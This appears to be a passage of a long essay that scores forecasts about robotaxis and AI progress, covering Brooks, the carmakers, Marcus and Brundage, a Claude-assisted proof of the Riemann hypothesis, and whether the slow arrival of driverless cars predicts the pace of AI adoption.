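| Phoenix suburbs, October 2020 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| San Francisco, paid rides with a waiting list, August 2023 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 2.73 |
| San Francisco, everyone, June 2024 | 0.46 | 1.46 | 3.15 |

Brooks was too pessimistic and General Motors too optimistic whichever opening is counted, but whether Ford's date was too early or too late depends on the choice. The choice matters less for the ten cities. Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) confirms that Waymo had reached ten markets by invitation on February 24, 2026, and using that date shortens every wait by half a year. There is a good case for using that date because the waiting lists didn't keep the service small. Waymo carried nearly 150,000 people in Dallas before it opened to everyone there.

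### How sure were they?

The ratios measure how far off a date was, not how firmly the forecaster believed it. Suppose that "no earlier than 2032" meant that Brooks saw a 10% chance of an earlier opening. The service did open earlier, so his Brier score (lower is better) is

(0.1 − 1)² = 0.81

If he meant a 40% chance, it is

(0.4 − 1)² = 0.36

If he meant the 100% certainty he once expressed, it is 1.

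General Motors' score also depends on the probability we assume. If the company gave its 2019 launch a 90% chance, it scores 0.9² = 0.81, and if it gave 60%, it scores 0.36. A scorer who assumes that Brooks was cautious and General Motors was certain will find that the skeptic won easily, while one who makes the opposite assumptions about the same statements will find the reverse.

### Problems with the comparison

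The table's nine rows amount to less evidence than they appear to, because they are not independent. Waymo alone determined both actual dates. If Alphabet had stopped paying for it in 2023, as General Motors soon did with Cruise, the first city might still lack a driverless service and Brooks's date of 2032 could look wise. The 23 promises that fell due also overlap, since they came from only 18 organizations, with three from Ford alone, and several relied on the same suppliers. Audi planned to use Nvidia's computers to meet its 2020 date (Korosec, 2017, *Audi Is Using Nvidia Tech to Bring Self-Driving Cars to Market*). BMW and the parts maker Delphi were both working with Mobileye, which makes driving software and chips. These companies could easily have missed their dates for the same reason.

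Brooks mostly predicted the earliest date by which something could happen, while the companies mostly predicted the latest, so his predictions could almost never prove too optimistic, nor theirs too pessimistic. The finding that skeptics erred toward pessimism and executives toward optimism is therefore partly a result of how each side phrased its predictions. When Brooks did give a latest date, predicting that a city would close a district to human drivers by 2031, he appears to have been too optimistic.

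Fame also distorts the record, because skeptics can look right before their predictions have been tested. If 50 people in 2018 had each drawn a different year from 2019 to 2068 at random for the first big-city robotaxi service, 45 of them would still have looked right at the end of 2023. A reporter could have presented any of the 45 as a skeptic with a perfect record, though only one had drawn 2024. The Los Angeles Times presented skeptics as vindicated in January 2024, when their record looked about as good as it did at any point in the period.

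This charge applies less to Brooks, because he published his list when doubt was unpopular. Ten weeks earlier, The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO* (2017) had declared that anyone who didn't see driverless cars as imminent was "in denial". Brooks also kept his failed predictions public. The charge applies more to skeptics as a group, since nobody kept a list of them in 2017 as Driverless Future did for the industry. An engineer may have predicted "around 2024" on a blog that has since been forgotten.

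The executives had reasons to give early dates regardless of what they expected. Hawkins (2024), in *Dude, where's my self-driving car?*, argues that they did it for money. By some estimates, more than $160 billion went into the industry over about a dozen years, and a company that told investors to wait until 2030 would have struggled to get its share. A date can also be a target for a company's own staff, and a manager may sensibly set one that the team has only a one-in-three chance of meeting.

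The promises are therefore poor evidence of what executives privately thought, but it is still fair to score them as forecasts, because the public had to treat them that way. General Motors gave investors its date as an expectation, not a hope. It also gave up the date before the deadline. In 2019 Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, said the San Francisco launch would slip past the end of the year because the cars needed much more testing, according to Emerj. The comparison scores only the original date, so it gives no credit for the correction. Brooks marks such withdrawals with orange arrows in his table, but only the ones he happened to notice.

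Finally, Brooks scores his own predictions. His rule about remote help favors him in two ways, because under it the executives' promises remain unfulfilled and his own 2032 prediction still stands. He at least applies the rule consistently to those two, though he relaxed it for his prediction about fifty cities, where doing so couldn't hurt him.

The pseudonymous writer gwern called Brooks's complaints about Waymo "absurd to the point of dishonesty" and accused him of dwelling on Tesla even though only the best car matters to whether driverless cars exist. The second point is correct about the first-city event, which needed only one successful company, but it is unfair to Brooks's scorecards, which discuss Waymo at length. Companies also judge their own work, and Waymo decides what to call a city. An outside judge with rules written in 2018 would have been better than either Brooks or the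 companies.

### Where each side went wrong

Both sides misjudged the hardest part of the engineering. Hawkins calls the industry's mistake the "long tail of 9s", meaning that a car can become 99.9% as good as a human driver and still meet edge cases that stop it from closing the gap. Executives saw cars that handled nearly all driving and assumed the rest would follow in a few years. The skeptics correctly doubted this, but many of them assumed that no one could run a service until the software could handle the rest. Waymo opened its service by using maps, extra sensors and remote staff to make up for what the software couldn't do.

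| Error | Industry | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | Expected to solve them within a few years | Expected them to block any large service until solved |
| Product | Nissan, Audi, BMW and others promised cars for sale | Litman's forecast and Shladover's freeway cars also assumed private buyers |
| Order | Ford correctly put taxis before private cars | Brooks put free pick-up after fixed stops in fifty cities; Shladover left city taxis off his near-term list |
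| Money | General Motors and Ford didn't stay long enough to deliver | Piekniewski and Marcus took other companies' failures as a sign that Waymo would fail |
| Outside help | Assumed the cars would need no changes to the roads | Brooks expected special lanes and marked stops |

When Fields announced Ford's 2021 date (third row), he said the public would not be able to buy such a car for several more years. He was wrong about the year and about Ford, but right that fleets would come first and operate only in limited areas. Shladover, Brooks and the expert panel all did worse at predicting that order. A reader in 2018 would have done best to accept the industry's description of the service but expect it later than the industry predicted.

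The skeptics erred in both directions. Litman predicted that fully autonomous cars would be on sale around 2020, and Shladover expected self-driving freeway cars by 2026. Both dates were too early. Litman and Shladover had accepted the industry's idea of the product and only added a few years to its timeline.

### Before and after 2023

One way to compare the forecasts is to ask at the end of each year whether a major US city has a robotaxi service open to everyone. Brooks's date amounts to answering no every year through 2031, General Motors' to answering yes from 2019 on, and Ford's to answering yes from 2021 on. The right answer was no through 2023 and yes in 2024 and 2025, and it will be yes at the end of 2026 unless Waymo stops service in San Francisco this month. The table gives the number of wrong answers for each forecast.

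| Year-ends | Brooks | Ford | General Motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2023 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 2024–2026 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total so far | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2027–2031, if the service stays open | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total by the end of 2031 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Up to 2023 the skeptics were clearly more accurate. None of Brooks's predictions had proved wrong, and people who doubted the carmakers' dates were right almost every time. Even if the Phoenix suburbs count against them, the skeptics were right about the carmakers and about every large city.

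Since then the skeptics have done worse on robotaxis. Brooks now has as many wrong answers as Ford in the tally, and will have more than General Motors in 2029 if the service survives. His later thinking made his forecast less accurate. In January 2022, after four years of disappointing news, he wrote that progress would be "even slower than I thought". Cruise was charging for driverless rides in San Francisco that year, and Waymo opened there to everyone two and a half years after he wrote this. Under his strict rule about remote help, he has no wrong answers, while Ford has six and General Motors eight, so the verdict on robotaxis depends on the definition. On private driverless cars, the skeptics were still ahead in late 2026 under any definition.

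The industry's forecasts also differed in accuracy after 2023. Waymo promised service in Austin and Atlanta for 2025 and delivered it in both. It then promised five more cities for 2026 and was operating in all of them by the end of February. Musk said in October 2025 that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, but by November he was talking of doubling the fleet, which Brooks calculates would bring it to 60 cars. Combining the two companies' records would hide how good Waymo had become at forecasting its own growth. However, Waymo's forecasts covered only a year or so and concerned plans already under way, so they were much easier to get right than the ones from 2017.

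Calibration is harder to judge than accuracy because it requires stated probabilities, and almost nobody gave any. A rough check is possible for Brooks, who was 100% sure of his dates. Seven of his earliest dates for driverless cars and their infrastructure have been tested, and six (86%) held. Three of those six concerned special lanes and a garage that nobody was seriously trying to build. Without them, he was right about three out of four. He was overconfident, because someone who is 100% sure should never be wrong, and he missed the prediction that mattered most.

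The executives were much further off. Between two and six of their 23 predictions came true on time, or 9% to 26%. If they meant their dates as 80% likely, their average Brier score is between 0.48 and 0.59, where higher is worse. That is about twice the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% every time. They would have been well calibrated only if they had meant each date as about one-in-six likely, which is not how companies present launch dates.

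Brooks's confidence matched his results better than the executives' apparent confidence matched theirs, partly because it is easier to be right that something won't happen before a given date than to be right about when it will. The other skeptics' calibration can't be judged, because they gave so few dates and no probabilities.

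## How the same skeptics' predictions about AI fared

Rodney Brooks and Gary Marcus also made dated predictions about AI and robots in general. How those predictions fared helps show whether they understood driverless cars particularly well or simply doubted new technology. Predictions about software and robots need separate scores because software had advanced much faster by late 2026.

### Brooks on software

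When Brooks wrote his list in 2018, the leading AI method was deep learning, in which a network with many layers of simple units learns from examples. He expected people to notice its limits and move on to other methods. The verdicts in the last column are based only on each entry's wording.

| Entry | Date | His mark | By the plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The popular press has "stories that the era of Deep Learning is over" | BY 2020 | Right (2021) | Doubtful |
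| A "generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning" appears | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right (2024) | Not yet; open until the end of 2027 |
| A conversational agent that "carries long term context" and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns | Lab demo NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic (2026) | Roughly right |

In January 2020, Brooks thought reporters were close to declaring the era of deep learning over but had not done so. A year later he decided that they had, because outlets such as The Economist had accepted that the method was oversold. That was a weaker claim than saying the era was over. Any reporter who had gone that far would have been wrong, since ChatGPT and its successors all use deep learning.

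That fact also undermines his credit for predicting the "next big thing". He now says it was large language models (LLMs), programs like ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. LLMs became famous in the earliest year he had predicted. He had also predicted that the next big thing would come from already published work, and the key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, had appeared in June 2017. In January 2026 Brooks answered "No and yes" to the question of whether he had seen LLMs coming, and admitted that he was lucky with the date.

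Brooks had judged his prediction much more harshly before the result was known. In January 2022 he wrote that all the candidates he could see for the next big thing in AI, including the method behind LLMs, were derivatives of deep learning. If the field produced nothing else, he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade". He thought something was going on with language models, but nothing as important as people imagined. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones* (2023) quotes him as saying, about two months after ChatGPT's release, that people were "completely misjudging some new AI demo". Around then he thought the next big thing might be neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. By January 2024 he had decided it was LLMs and marked his prediction correct.

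The standard he set in 2022 should count for more than the mark he gave himself two years later. In his 2026 scorecard, he describes LLMs as built on deep networks with many more layers, which makes them the next big thing within deep learning rather than beyond it. He deserves credit for expecting the breakthrough to come from an idea already in print. But he applies definitions inconsistently. He won't count Waymo's taxis because they differ from what people meant by "driverless" in 2018, yet he counts LLMs despite their not fitting what he wrote that year.

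He made the opposite mistake with the conversational agent and marked himself too harshly. In January 2024 he wrote that half of the prediction had come true, because ChatGPT could talk without falling into obvious patterns but remembered nothing beyond the current conversation. Two years later he judged the prediction too optimistic because LLMs still needed some form of memory for past events. But since 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations, using separate software that finds the relevant parts and gives them to the model. This memory is imperfect, and people who read a lot of ChatGPT's prose may disagree that it avoids obvious patterns. Still, 2025 was a good date for what the entry described, and it may be the best of his AI predictions.

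### Brooks on robots

| Entry | Date | His mark or remark | By the plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot that can "navigate around just about any US home", with its steps and clutter | Lab demo NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No lab demo yet (July 2026) | Lab date probably right; products open |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | Right, deployment called early (2026) | Lab date right; deployment very likely right |
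| A robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | NET 2028 | Right, called early (2026) | Open, very likely right |
| "Dexterous robot hands generally available" | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Very slow progress (2026) | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | None yet | Open |
| A robot with "any real idea about its own existence", or a six-year-old's understanding of humans | NIML | None yet | Open, with no clear test |

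Brooks now thinks he was too optimistic about most of these robots, although he was too pessimistic about taxis. In July 2026 he wrote that nobody had reliably demonstrated even one of the elder-care tasks, let alone several. He also refused to count the food delivery robots on city streets as progress toward package delivery. Each delivery takes at least three people: one to load the robot, the customer who unloads it, and a remote operator who can take over.

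The grade he gave his home-navigation prediction depends on a condition he added later. In January 2026 he excluded small four-legged robots because they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful in a house except scramble about. The 2018 entry required only that a robot get around, so a four-legged robot that climbs stairs might count. But he notes that such robots slip and can't open unfamiliar doors, so probably none could navigate "just about any US home" before 2026.

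Brooks's later dates for this robot conflict with his own rule that robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a lab demonstration before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time. If someone had demonstrated a home robot in July 2026, the rule would put an affordable, reliable one in mid-2036 at the earliest, after his date of 2035. He agrees that both product dates are in "real danger", although a delay can't refute them because they are lower bounds.

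Similarly, he reports good progress with suction grippers but very little with jointed robot hands. He more recently predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. If so, dexterous robot hands would have less than four years to become generally available by his 2040 deadline, beside which he wrote "I hope!" in 2018.

People may never agree on whether Brooks was right about a robot understanding humans as a six-year-old does. The phrase "any real idea" in his entry refers to something inside the machine that nobody knows how to measure, so two people could watch the same robot in 2049 and disagree about whether it qualifies. A chatbot in late 2026 can explain why a child might cry over a broken toy, and some people would call that understanding humans, but the entry is about a robot.

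### Marcus's predictions for 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025, Marcus published 25 predictions for the year, sorted by confidence, and a year later he made a shorter list for 2026. The table gives the main ones about AI systems and the companies that make them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost any mental work a person can.

| Year | Prediction | Confidence | Result by late 2026 |
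|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AGI | High | Right |
| 2025 | AI agents hyped, but far from reliable except perhaps in very narrow uses | High | Mostly right; coding was a large exception |
| 2025 | Made-up facts and reasoning errors continue | High | Right, but almost certain in advance |
| 2025 | AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce | High | Right |
| 2025 | No humanoid robot remotely as capable as Rosie, the cartoon housekeeper | High | Right |
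| 2025 | The valuations of major AI companies could start to fall | Medium | Wrong; they rose |
| 2026 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Not stated | Right so far by most definitions |
| 2026 | Humanoid home robots are "all demo and very little product" | Not stated | Right so far |
| 2026 | People will remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble" | Not stated | Looks wrong |

Outside judges broadly agree with Marcus about 2025. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, found that agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had fallen short of the hype outside coding. In one case, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks two forecasts for 2025 as missed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that agents would join the workforce that year, and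 Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of it. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus describes offering Musk a bet against his date, which an investor then offered to raise to $10 million.

His count of 16 correct out of 17 high-confidence predictions is less impressive than it looks. In nine of the 17, he predicted that something would "continue", and in most of the rest, that something big wouldn't happen within 12 months. Such predictions usually come true, even in a fast-moving field. The AGI prediction earned more credit because Musk had publicly forecast the opposite.

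Marcus's financial predictions fared worse. In his review of 2024, he admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", and he was then wrong about valuations in 2025. For 2026, he predicted that 2025 would prove to be the peak, but according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026), the Nasdaq share index set a record in October 2026 before falling. He had said that valuations might rise again first, which makes the prediction hard to refute.

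His lists also gave readers little warning of how quickly AI models would improve. At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that many people would agree that scaling, or making models larger, had reached diminishing returns. Brooks had made a similar remark a year earlier. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reports a best score of 8% in early 2025 on its very difficult questions from many academic subjects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% on the same exam for a model that could use tools. Some of that gain came from tools and better training, so Marcus may still be right that making models larger brings diminishing returns by itself. But anyone who took "diminishing returns" to mean that progress was slowing was badly misled.

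Other people also underestimated AI's progress in 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, scores its author's own January forecasts. By early March, the forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too conservative. In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt mocked inflated claims about AI, which led to a bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a top mathematics journal. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

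### The Riemann proof

The hardest case for the skeptics is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On August 10, 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that its AI model Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof around 2035, according to a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

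Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that it shows much about AI in general. He gave three main reasons:

- Alpöge had guided the work for months, so AI did not do it alone.
- Claude relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of mathematics, and fields like medicine and business have nothing similar.
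- The proof was 250,000 pages long and, as far as he had heard, introduced no new technique.

Marcus is right that Alpöge's guidance was important, but Alpöge himself said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". And mathematicians had had Lean and its library for years without proving the hypothesis. The complaint about length was soon out of date. The original proof had 17.4 million lines (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), but five days later there was a version with 76,000, which Rubinstein confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

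His point about checking is much stronger. When a computer can reliably check every attempt, an AI system can make an enormous number of them and keep the ones that work. No program can check a contract negotiation or the way a robot lifts a patient as reliably. This fits the difference between Brooks's record on software and his record on robots.

Marcus also compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion, which led to little outside chess. That comparison is weak because Deep Blue was built only for chess, whereas Claude models also write software and answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

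Six weeks before the proof, Marcus had been more open-minded. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the system behind hundreds of new mathematical results from OpenAI might be a real step toward AGI or might have "no generality whatsoever". Because he allowed for both outcomes, his statement can't be marked right or wrong. He also complained, reasonably, that the company had not disclosed its method or how often the system failed.

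### The bet with Miles Brundage

On December 30, 2024, Marcus also made a bet about AI progress with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Marcus wins otherwise. The right-hand column is an estimate, not a ruling by the judges.

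| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain its plot and characters | Probably within reach |
| Answer similar questions about a new novel | Probably done |
| Write obituaries and short biographies of New York Times quality with no made-up facts | Within reach, if errors are rare enough |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Uncertain |
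| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Probably within reach |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Close, but "bug-free" is a severe test |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and nonfiction with little or no human help | No clear example |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | No clear example |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable in mathematics |
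| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Probably done, though nobody may have run the exact test |

Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. Even if AI does the seven that don't involve prize-level books, screenplays or discoveries, it must also do one of the three that do. If the judges decide that its code isn't reliably bug-free, it must do two of those three.

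The discovery task looks like his best chance, but he could lose it over the words "little or no human involvement." Alpöge guided the Riemann proof for months. In September 2026 Scientific American reported an AI-linked solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster soon suggested that its origins might be less clear than they seemed. The judges must also decide whether a result in pure mathematics is a "scientific" discovery of Nobel caliber, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

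The terms also help Brundage by counting a task if AI could do it for a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. The two men made the last task easier, too, by letting a system pass if it converts 20 out of 20 papers whose proofs depend mainly on mathematics already in the computer libraries.

The stakes, however, are heavily against him. He gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, while Marcus gives only $2,000 to one of his if he wins. If *p* is the chance that Brundage wins, the bet is worth taking for him only if

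$2,000*p* − $20,000(1 − *p*) > 0

which means that *p* must be above 91%. If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely, each would need about an 89% chance for him to reach that figure. Marcus, on the other hand, should accept these odds if he thinks he has even a 10% chance of winning. Taking the bet therefore shows very little about how confident he is, and the two men warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. They have also both pledged to give away their own stake whoever wins, so the result only determines who chooses the charity.

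In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They made that estimate before nearly all of the progress described above. With almost 13 months left, the bet looks much closer to even, although Brundage's 91% still seems too high.

Marcus might have been nearly certain to win with his original list of tasks, which included making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. He and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in robot hardware.

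## Does the lesson of driverless cars apply to AI forecasts?

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as driving, but other writers have used driverless cars as a model for AI in general. They argue that a convincing demonstration is a poor guide to when a dependable product will be available, and that anyone who expects AI to transform the economy within a few years is repeating the carmakers' mistake.

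### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy co-founded OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving program from 2017 to 2022. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, he recalled taking an early Waymo ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. He said the car drove perfectly and he thought the technology was very close. Waymo's San Francisco service opened to everyone ten years later.

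Karpathy thinks what he calls the "demo-to-product gap" is widest where failure has serious consequences. He describes closing it as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. He said the team at Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

That comes to between 1.7 and 2.5 years per nine. Going from 90% to 99.999% takes four more nines, so at Tesla's pace it would take 7 to 10 years:

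4 × (5 ÷ 3) ≈ 6.7 years

4 × (5 ÷ 2) = 10 years

Karpathy also expects AI agents to need about a decade before they can work like an employee or an intern. He said he reached that figure by averaging his impressions from 15 years in the field, and that "it just feels like a decade to me."

Karpathy applies the argument to software that companies depend on, where one mistake can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had heard people say that driving is harder than writing software because a human driver makes a mistake only about once in seven years. But he noted that an AI system coding nonstop would get through seven years' worth of work, and reach its mistake, much sooner. Karpathy exempts casual programs that people have AI write for their own use, since they do little harm if they break.

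Each nine could take less time than the last, even if it takes the same amount of work. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He thinks Karpathy is wrong to expect the next ten years of AI to resemble the last ten, because investment has grown enormously and AI already speeds up AI research. Suppose engineers gain half a nine in the first year. At a constant pace, four nines take eight years. If the pace doubles every year, they gain 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 3.5 nines in three years and reach four soon after.

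Karpathy had found AI of little help with an unusual 8,000-line program because the models kept reverting to the standard way of doing things. Mowshowitz had noticed the same tendency and conceded that it was evidence for a longer wait.

### Why adoption takes so long

In September 2017, before he published any dated predictions, Brooks made a broader argument in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017). He complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how quickly. In a version for MIT Technology Review, which Decision Management Community quotes, he wrote that many AI researchers imagine a world that is already digital, in which a new system soon changes factories and supply chains. He argued that almost all innovations in robotics and AI take "far, far, longer" to spread than people expect.

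Brooks's August 2026 *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* separates four processes that forecasters tend to confuse and gives numbers for them.

| Process | How long it takes, according to Brooks | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, from the first model in 1943 to their success at labeling images in 2012 |
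| Hype | A year or so | Bus advertisements for AI agents in San Francisco: none in mid-2025, nearly everywhere a year later |
| Wide deployment | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, which began in 1991 and which Microsoft adopted in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of deployment at scale | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

A reader asked whether these periods were getting shorter, perhaps to ten years. Brooks replied that there was "no reason to assume that this time is different" except wishful thinking. This is a weak answer, because his examples don't include any software that spread quickly. Brooks himself argued in 2018 that mobile phones spread quickly because they didn't have to displace the old network. By that argument, AI software should also spread quickly, since an office can start using it without giving anything up.

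The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the fullest version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish the invention of a method, such as large language models, from the products built with it. Individuals and firms then have to adopt those products, and organizations and laws have to change around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these last steps to take decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they redesigned their buildings and jobs around it.

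Narayanan and Kapoor use driverless cars as an example of how slow the earlier steps can be. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Driverless cars also improved through a loop, in which better driving allowed harder tests, which produced better data. But this took over two decades, because nobody could safely put many more cars on the road until the previous version had proved safe. They expect similar loops in each industry, and sometimes in each company, because much of what workers know isn't written down.

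Narayanan and Kapoor add that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. This makes it more robust than Karpathy's, but also means that no test score could refute it. In the same reply to Karpathy, Mowshowitz calls a future in which AI is a normal technology possible but unlikely. He seems to be rejecting a different claim, because he describes that future as one in which AI progress stalls, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't require a stall.

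They disagree more directly with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligent AI mostly inside its own laboratory. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement to whether researchers need feedback from real use before they can make the next advance. Waymo's engineers clearly needed it, but a laboratory working on mathematics or computer code may need much less.

### Where the comparison breaks down

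One of several objections Patel raised with Karpathy was that engineers spent much of the wait for driverless cars on basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who is waving traffic down another road. Today's AI models already have much of this, he argued, so putting them to work in a new occupation might be like taking a finished driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of it the models really have. Waymo went from five cities to 14 in 15 months, which suggests that expansion can be fast once the car works.

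Patel also pointed out that serving one more customer with software costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed and said that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. Price trends support this. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

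Still, AI depends on data centers much as robotaxi services depend on fleets of cars. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related investment by companies worldwide will exceed $1 trillion in 2026. Data centers take years to plan and connect to power. But their chips can be switched between tasks within minutes, such as from drafting a contract to debugging a program, while a robotaxi in Phoenix can't serve riders in Boston.

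A third difference is that people can sell software that often fails. Let *h* be the time a person needs to do a job by hand, *c* the time it takes to have AI try it and to check the result, and *p* the chance that the result is good. If the person starts again whenever the AI fails, using it saves time when

*c* + (1 − *p*)*h* < *h*

which simplifies to *p* > *c* ÷ *h*. For an hour's work that takes ten minutes to check, AI only has to succeed more than one time in six. At 90%, the average job takes 16 minutes. If checking takes 50 minutes, though, AI has to succeed more than 83% of the time, and even at 90% the person saves only four minutes.

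Supervised driving is the extreme case. A person who watches the road for a whole trip, as a Tesla driver using Full Self-Driving must, spends as long checking as driving. So *c* equals *h*, and the system saves no time however reliable it is. Waymo no longer has this problem because its cars usually alert staff when they need help, so one employee can cover many cars. Anyone who assumes that companies will wait until AI is almost perfect before using it may be repeating the skeptics' error about robotaxis.

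The most ambitious objection is that AI might improve itself. The journalist Derek Thompson, setting out the case for superintelligence, writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets". If AI systems take over AI research, the delays in driverless cars, which depended entirely on human engineers, would be a poor guide to the pace of AI progress.

### A proof and a left turn

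These objections matter most where someone can catch a mistake before it does any harm. A computer-checked proof and a left turn across oncoming traffic are close to the two extremes. (All the numbers in this example are invented, except the size of Waymo's fleet.)

Suppose that an AI system finds a valid proof of some theorem in only 1% of its attempts, and that the proof-checking program never accepts an invalid one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one valid proof in 500 attempts is

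1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

The system is wrong 99 times out of 100, but by retrying, its user almost certainly ends up with a correct proof. The failures only use up computing time. When Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026, nobody was hurt, and the successful attempt came within months. Retrying only works if the model is already good enough to succeed occasionally. If the chance of success were one in a billion, 500 attempts would almost certainly fail. People also have to check that the statement in the computer's language is the one they meant to prove, but that is much less work than reading the proof.

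Now suppose that 4,000 robotaxis each make ten left turns across traffic every day and judge 99.99% of them correctly:

4,000 × 10 × 0.0001 = 4 bad turns a day

The cars judge 9,999 out of 10,000 turns correctly, but the company still has four dangerous events every day. To reduce them to one a year, the cars could misjudge only one turn in 14.6 million, which requires just over seven nines of reliability. The cars therefore need at least three more nines in Karpathy's "march of nines", while the mathematician finished well before reaching the cars' current level of reliability.

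While the car waits at the intersection, its software can revise its decision any number of times or choose a route that avoids the turn. Engineers can also rehearse the turn in simulation. But once the car pulls out in front of a truck, it can't start the turn over.

Most office work falls somewhere between driving and mathematics. A programmer can run tests before releasing code, but a security hole may pass every test and go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it. Karpathy's comparison with driving is a good one for errors like that, but programming is more like mathematics when tests do catch the errors.

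### Which forecasts the lesson fits

The table applies this distinction to five kinds of forecast.

| Forecast | Does the lesson fit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Robots at work in homes, hospitals and streets | Well | Mistakes do damage at once, and somebody has to build every machine |
| AI replacing whole jobs | Fairly well | A job includes tasks that are hard to check, and organizations change slowly |
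| Businesses using AI for some of their work | Partly | They can start cheaply, but changing how they work takes longer |
| AI doing AI research by itself | Unclear | Experiments give a score, but a score can mislead |
| Scores on tasks that a computer can check | Poorly | Failed attempts are cheap, and models can learn from the results |

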